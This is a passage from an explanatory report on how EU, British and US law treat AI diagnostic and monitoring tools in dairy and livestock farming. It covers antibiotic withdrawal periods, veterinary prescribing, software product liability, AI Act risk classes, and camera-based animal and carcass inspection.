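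Great Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. In England, people charged with a food hygiene offence have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A farmer could argue that paying for a well-regarded program was a reasonable precaution. This argument would probably fail here, because the correct figure was on the data sheet and took a minute to check. No court seems to have ruled on it in a reported case.

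In the United States, federal law treats milk containing an unsafe drug residue as adulterated, and prosecutors can bring a misdemeanour charge without proving that the farmer knew about the residue. States follow the Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, a model code under which dairies test every tanker for penicillin and related drugs before processing the milk. After a positive test, the farm cannot ship milk again until its milk tests clean.

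The milk supply contract usually decides who pays for the lost load, often the farmer. A 25,000-litre tanker at €0.45 a litre would cost €11,250, which the farmer may want to recover from the software maker. It then matters which advice was wrong. Treating a healthy cow does not by itself put penicillin in the tank, because the farmer could have waited six days and lost only her own milk. The maker could therefore blame the early sale if its program had only misdiagnosed the cow, but would find that much harder if the program had supplied the three-day figure.

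### What a vet must do before prescribing

EU Regulation 2019/6 on veterinary medicines has applied since January 2022. Antibiotics require a prescription, which a vet may write only after "a clinical examination or any other proper assessment" of the animal or group. The regulation does not define a proper assessment. Its wording suggests that a vet could reasonably claim to have made one by studying a cow's sensor readings and records and asking the farmer to describe her milk. It also suggests that signing whatever the program recommends would not be enough, because the assessment has to be the vet's own.

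In the example, the farmer probably had the penicillin in the cupboard under a standing protocol. If the protocol required staff to look at the milk before treating and the farmer skipped that step, the vet has a good defence. If it required them to treat every cow on the alert list, the vet shares responsibility for the needless treatment. The vet would still not be responsible for the early sale if the prescription stated the six-day withdrawal period. EU prescriptions for food-producing animals must state this period, even when it is zero.

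In Great Britain, the Veterinary Medicines Regulations 2013 require the vet to have assessed the animal and to have it under their care. A vet who does not meet these requirements could also face a negligence claim from the farmer or disciplinary action under the professional codes described in the previous section.

Since June 2023, American farmers have needed a vet's authorisation for all antibiotics that matter in human medicine. Federal rules on off-label use also require a veterinarian-client-patient relationship, which has these elements:

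1. The vet has taken responsibility for medical judgements about the animals, and the client has agreed to follow the vet's instructions.
2. The vet knows the animals well enough to make at least a preliminary diagnosis.
3. The vet is available for follow-up if the treatment fails or causes harm.

The federal definition also requires the vet to have recently seen the animals and to know how the farm keeps them, through examinations or timely visits. A vet who has seen a herd only on a dashboard would not meet this definition. For other prescriptions, state law usually sets the requirements, and some states are more open to remote consultations.

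EU law is much stricter than American law about antibiotics for healthy animals. It distinguishes metaphylaxis (treating a group after a vet has diagnosed the disease in some of its members) from prophylaxis (treating animals before any show signs). Metaphylaxis is lawful only if the disease is likely to spread through the group and there is no suitable alternative. Antibiotic prophylaxis is lawful only in exceptional cases, for an individual animal, when the risk of infection is very high and the consequences are likely to be severe. Farmers may not use antibiotics routinely or to make up for poor hygiene. Great Britain adopted similar restrictions in 2024.

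American feedlots call injecting calves with antibiotics on arrival metaphylaxis, but EU law counts it as prophylaxis if no calf in the group is ill. The EU allows prophylaxis only in exceptional cases where the risk of infection is "very high", a rule that is hard to reconcile with blanket dry-cow treatment. A risk score such as Whisper could help a European vet justify treating one animal, but the regulation gives no figure for a "very high" risk. Whisper also selected most of the calves in its trial, which would be difficult to defend as exceptional cases.

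### Withdrawal periods and records

Before choosing a medicine's withdrawal period, regulators set a maximum residue limit for each food, based on how much of the drug a person could safely consume every day. The company then measures how quickly residues fall in treated animals. EU regulators choose a period long enough for residues to be below the limit in 95% of animals, with 95% statistical confidence, while American regulators use 99% of animals. Many cows' residues will therefore fall below the limit before the period ends, so a farmer who once sold milk too soon without being caught has learned little about the risk.

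EU vets may depart from the label when no authorised medicine is suitable, under their direct personal responsibility. If the medicine has no withdrawal period for the species they are treating, Regulation 2019/6 sets the minimum:

| Food | Medicine has a period for this food in another species | Medicine not authorised for animals producing this food |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | Longest period × 1.5 | 28 days |
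| Milk | Longest period × 1.5 | 7 days |
| Eggs | Longest period × 1.5 | 10 days |

For example, if the longest milk withdrawal period on the label is four days, for sheep, a vet who gives the medicine to a cow must set a period of at least six days. Special minimums apply to medicines with a zero withdrawal period.

American law requires the vet to set a "substantially extended" withdrawal period supported by scientific information, but gives no formula for calculating it. The vet must also make sure that staff can identify the treated animals, and must take steps to prevent illegal residues. A program with the right data sheet could do the EU multiplication reliably. Applying the American rule is riskier for a language model because it requires judging evidence, particularly as none of the studies described earlier measured errors in withdrawal periods.

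In both the EU and the US, farmers may not depart from a medicine's label without a vet's instruction. A farmer who doubles the labelled dose because a chatbot suggested it breaks the law, even if the cow recovers. In either place, even vets cannot give food-producing animals certain drugs, such as chloramphenicol, which they can give to cats and dogs. Following advice drawn from pet medicine can therefore be illegal on a farm.

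EU farmers must record the medicine, the animal, the date, the prescribing vet and the withdrawal period, and keep the records for five years. British farmers must also keep medicine records for five years. The US federal rule on off-label use requires vets to keep records for two years. None of these laws requires anyone to save the software's advice. A farmer who may later want to blame the software should keep a copy of its advice, with the date and the software version.

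### Suing the software maker

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, expressly including software, even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

The directive probably won't help the farmer in the example. Only natural persons can claim, so a farm run as a company cannot. A farmer who personally owns the herd can claim for some damaged property, but not for "property used exclusively for professional purposes". On an ordinary reading, that excludes a commercial dairy herd and the milk in the tank. The farmer also can't claim for lost income alone, because the directive covers only losses that follow from an injury, damaged property or the loss of non-professional data.

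The word "exclusively" leaves some room for argument. The 1985 directive covered property only if it was of a type ordinarily meant for private use and the claimant used it mainly for that purpose. Under the new wording, a family that keeps four cows, drinks some of the milk and sells the rest would seem to have a claim if a program recommended ten times the right dose and the overdose killed a cow. A commercial farmer with 200 cows who takes home a jug of milk each morning might try the same argument. A court might well dismiss that private use as trivial, but the new directive sets no minimum share of private use and no court has decided the point.

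A consumer is in a stronger position. Someone with a penicillin allergy who falls ill from the milk can claim for personal injury. Milk is also a product, so the farmer and the dairy are possible defendants. The consumer could also sue the software maker, arguing that the wrong withdrawal period made the program defective. The farmer's mistake would not reduce the maker's liability to the consumer, and if several businesses are liable, the consumer can recover the full amount from any of them.

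The maker also remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control. Once the consumer's claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant documents. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect, though the maker can try to rebut that presumption. The consumer would still have to show that they drank the contaminated milk and that the residue made them ill, which could be difficult after a dairy had mixed milk from many farms.

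It is less clear whether wrong advice counts as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A program that looks up a withdrawal period and displays the wrong one seems closer to a faulty machine than to a newspaper. A chatbot that states the wrong period within a paragraph of text has features of both, and no court has decided which comparison is right.

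The farmer's realistic options are contract and negligence claims, which the directive leaves to national law. The result would depend on what the maker promised and on the licence terms. If the licence limited damages to one year's fee of €600, the farmer would recover about 5% of the €11,250, unless national law overrode the limit. The directive prohibits such limits only for claims made under it, so it would not protect a farmer suing for breach of contract.

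British law gives the farmer similar options. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 excludes damage to business property more clearly than the new directive does, and it applies to "goods", which may not include software supplied without equipment. A farmer can still sue in contract or negligence, and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in the maker's standard terms.

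American product liability is mostly state law, and many states prevent a business from using it to recover purely financial losses. A farmer with such losses would have to claim under the contract or its warranties. A dead cow may count as damage to property other than the product, in which case the restriction would not apply. The milking-robot lawsuits could have clarified how these rules apply to faulty detection, but the parties settled.

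### What regulators check before sale

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Makers must manage risks, document how they built the system, provide for human oversight and tell users how accurate the system is. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to.

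Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, which include policing, education and recruitment but not animal health. A system can also be high-risk as a product, or as a safety component of one, but only if a law listed in Annex I covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. EU medical-device law is on that list, but it defines a medical device as one for use on human beings. Software that reads X-rays of calves therefore cannot be high-risk under that law, although software that reads X-rays of people can. A diagnostic app or chatbot for livestock, sold without any equipment, is outside the high-risk class.

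The position is less clear for tools with hardware. Collars and boluses that transmit by radio fall under the radio equipment law, which is also on the list. But as the European Commission notes, manufacturers can assess the ordinary safety of radio equipment themselves, so a typical collar should not meet the condition that an outside body must assess the product.

Milking robots count as machinery, another listed category. Whether a robot's mastitis detector could be high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. Under the Act, safety components include parts meant to protect people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The detector could arguably qualify, because cows are property and missed mastitis can harm them.

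The Commission's examples suggest a narrower reading. A system that targets farm chemicals may qualify because a mistake could endanger people nearby, but a drone that forecasts yields does not, because purely financial loss doesn't count as danger. None of the examples concerns animal health. Software controlling a robot's arm, which could injure a cow or a worker, fits them better than a mastitis alert does. To be high-risk, a mastitis detector would also need to belong to a category of machinery that requires outside assessment. It is therefore probably not high-risk, but this is an inference from guidelines that were still a draft when their consultation closed in July 2026.

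The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since made this question less important. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

Some lighter duties apply whatever the risk class. A veterinary practice or farm business that uses AI must take measures to help its staff understand it, although the 2026 regulation makes clear that the business need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Chatbot makers must generally ensure that users know they are dealing with AI.

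The United States does not require animal devices to be approved before sale either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over equipment intended to diagnose or treat disease in animals, but companies that make only animal devices need not register, list their products or report problems after sale. Makers are responsible for ensuring that their devices are safe and effective. The FDA can act against a device that is adulterated or misbranded, for instance because of a false label, and it encourages vets and owners to report defects. The FDA's published examples of devices include needles and X-ray equipment but not software, so it is less certain that a chatbot counts as a device.

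Regulators scrutinise medicines much more closely. According to the FDA, an animal drug must be approved, conditionally approved or indexed before a company can legally sell it. In the United States, regulators in the example would have reviewed the penicillin but not the program that recommended it. The same is broadly true in Britain, where medical-device law covers only products for people and there is no equivalent of the AI Act. A British or American company may therefore sell an inaccurate mastitis program without prior approval, provided that it does not mislead buyers.

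### Can a camera do the daily inspection?

EU Directive 98/58/EC requires farmers to inspect animals at least once a day if the animals' welfare depends on frequent human attention, as that of housed dairy cows does. Farmers must also check automatic equipment every day if it is essential to the animals' health and well-being. They must repair any fault immediately or protect the animals until they can. A milking robot is clearly essential in this sense. A health camera arguably is too if the farm relies on it to find sick animals, so installing one may add to the farmer's daily checks.

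The directive does not specify who or what must carry out the inspection. However, it requires enough competent staff, and enough light for a thorough inspection at any time, which suggests that legislators expected a person to look at the animals. A farmer could still argue that monitoring by camera all day is a better inspection than a single walk-through by a person, since a one-hour walk through a house of 30,000 chickens allows 0.12 seconds per bird.

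Other EU rules are more explicit, requiring the owner or person responsible to inspect laying hens at least once a day and housed calves twice. An automatic score would not satisfy that wording, although a farmer watching live video might claim to be inspecting the animals. In England, the Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007 require a thorough daily inspection to check that animals are in a state of well-being. A stockperson could use a camera's list to decide where to look first, but relying on the list alone would be legally risky, particularly as cameras miss some sick animals. No reported court decision appears to settle whether a camera can replace the inspection.

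Alerts could also become evidence against a farmer. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, a person responsible for an animal commits an offence if they cause it unnecessary suffering and knew, or should have known, that this was likely. If a camera flagged a cow as lame every day for three weeks and nobody checked her, a prosecutor could use the log to argue that the farmer should have known. The farmer could reply that most of the farm's alerts were false. Such a case could easily arise, because the farmers in Kentucky checked only about a fifth of their alerts.

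The US has no general federal law requiring daily inspection of farm animals. The Animal Welfare Act excludes livestock raised for food, and state cruelty laws vary.

### Cameras in the slaughterhouse

Cameras in slaughterhouses can grade carcasses for pricing or look for signs of disease, and the law treats these jobs differently. EU countries may authorise machines to grade beef carcasses for shape and fat, but only after a test that compares their grades with those of a panel of human experts. In the US, government graders also use cameras to assess beef quality. A grading error can cost the farmer or buyer money, but it does not affect the decision on whether the meat is safe.

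Officials decide whether meat is fit to eat. EU Regulation 2017/625 requires inspection before and after slaughter. An official vet can have trained assistants examine carcasses, and in poultry plants the company's own staff may help, but the official vet remains responsible for the inspection. British law keeps the same basic arrangement. In the US, government inspectors must examine the carcasses. Under these rules, a camera may help inspectors spot a suspicious liver or count damaged feet, but it cannot replace the official's decision.

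If an official accepts a camera's "normal" result and misses an abscess, the decision is still the official's. The slaughterhouse also remains responsible for the meat it sells, so it cannot use the camera or the inspection to excuse a problem it knew about. The law has not settled how much an official may rely on a camera before the inspection stops being their own. The machine used for pricing beef must pass an official accuracy test, but the mastitis program in the opening example could be sold in the EU without one.
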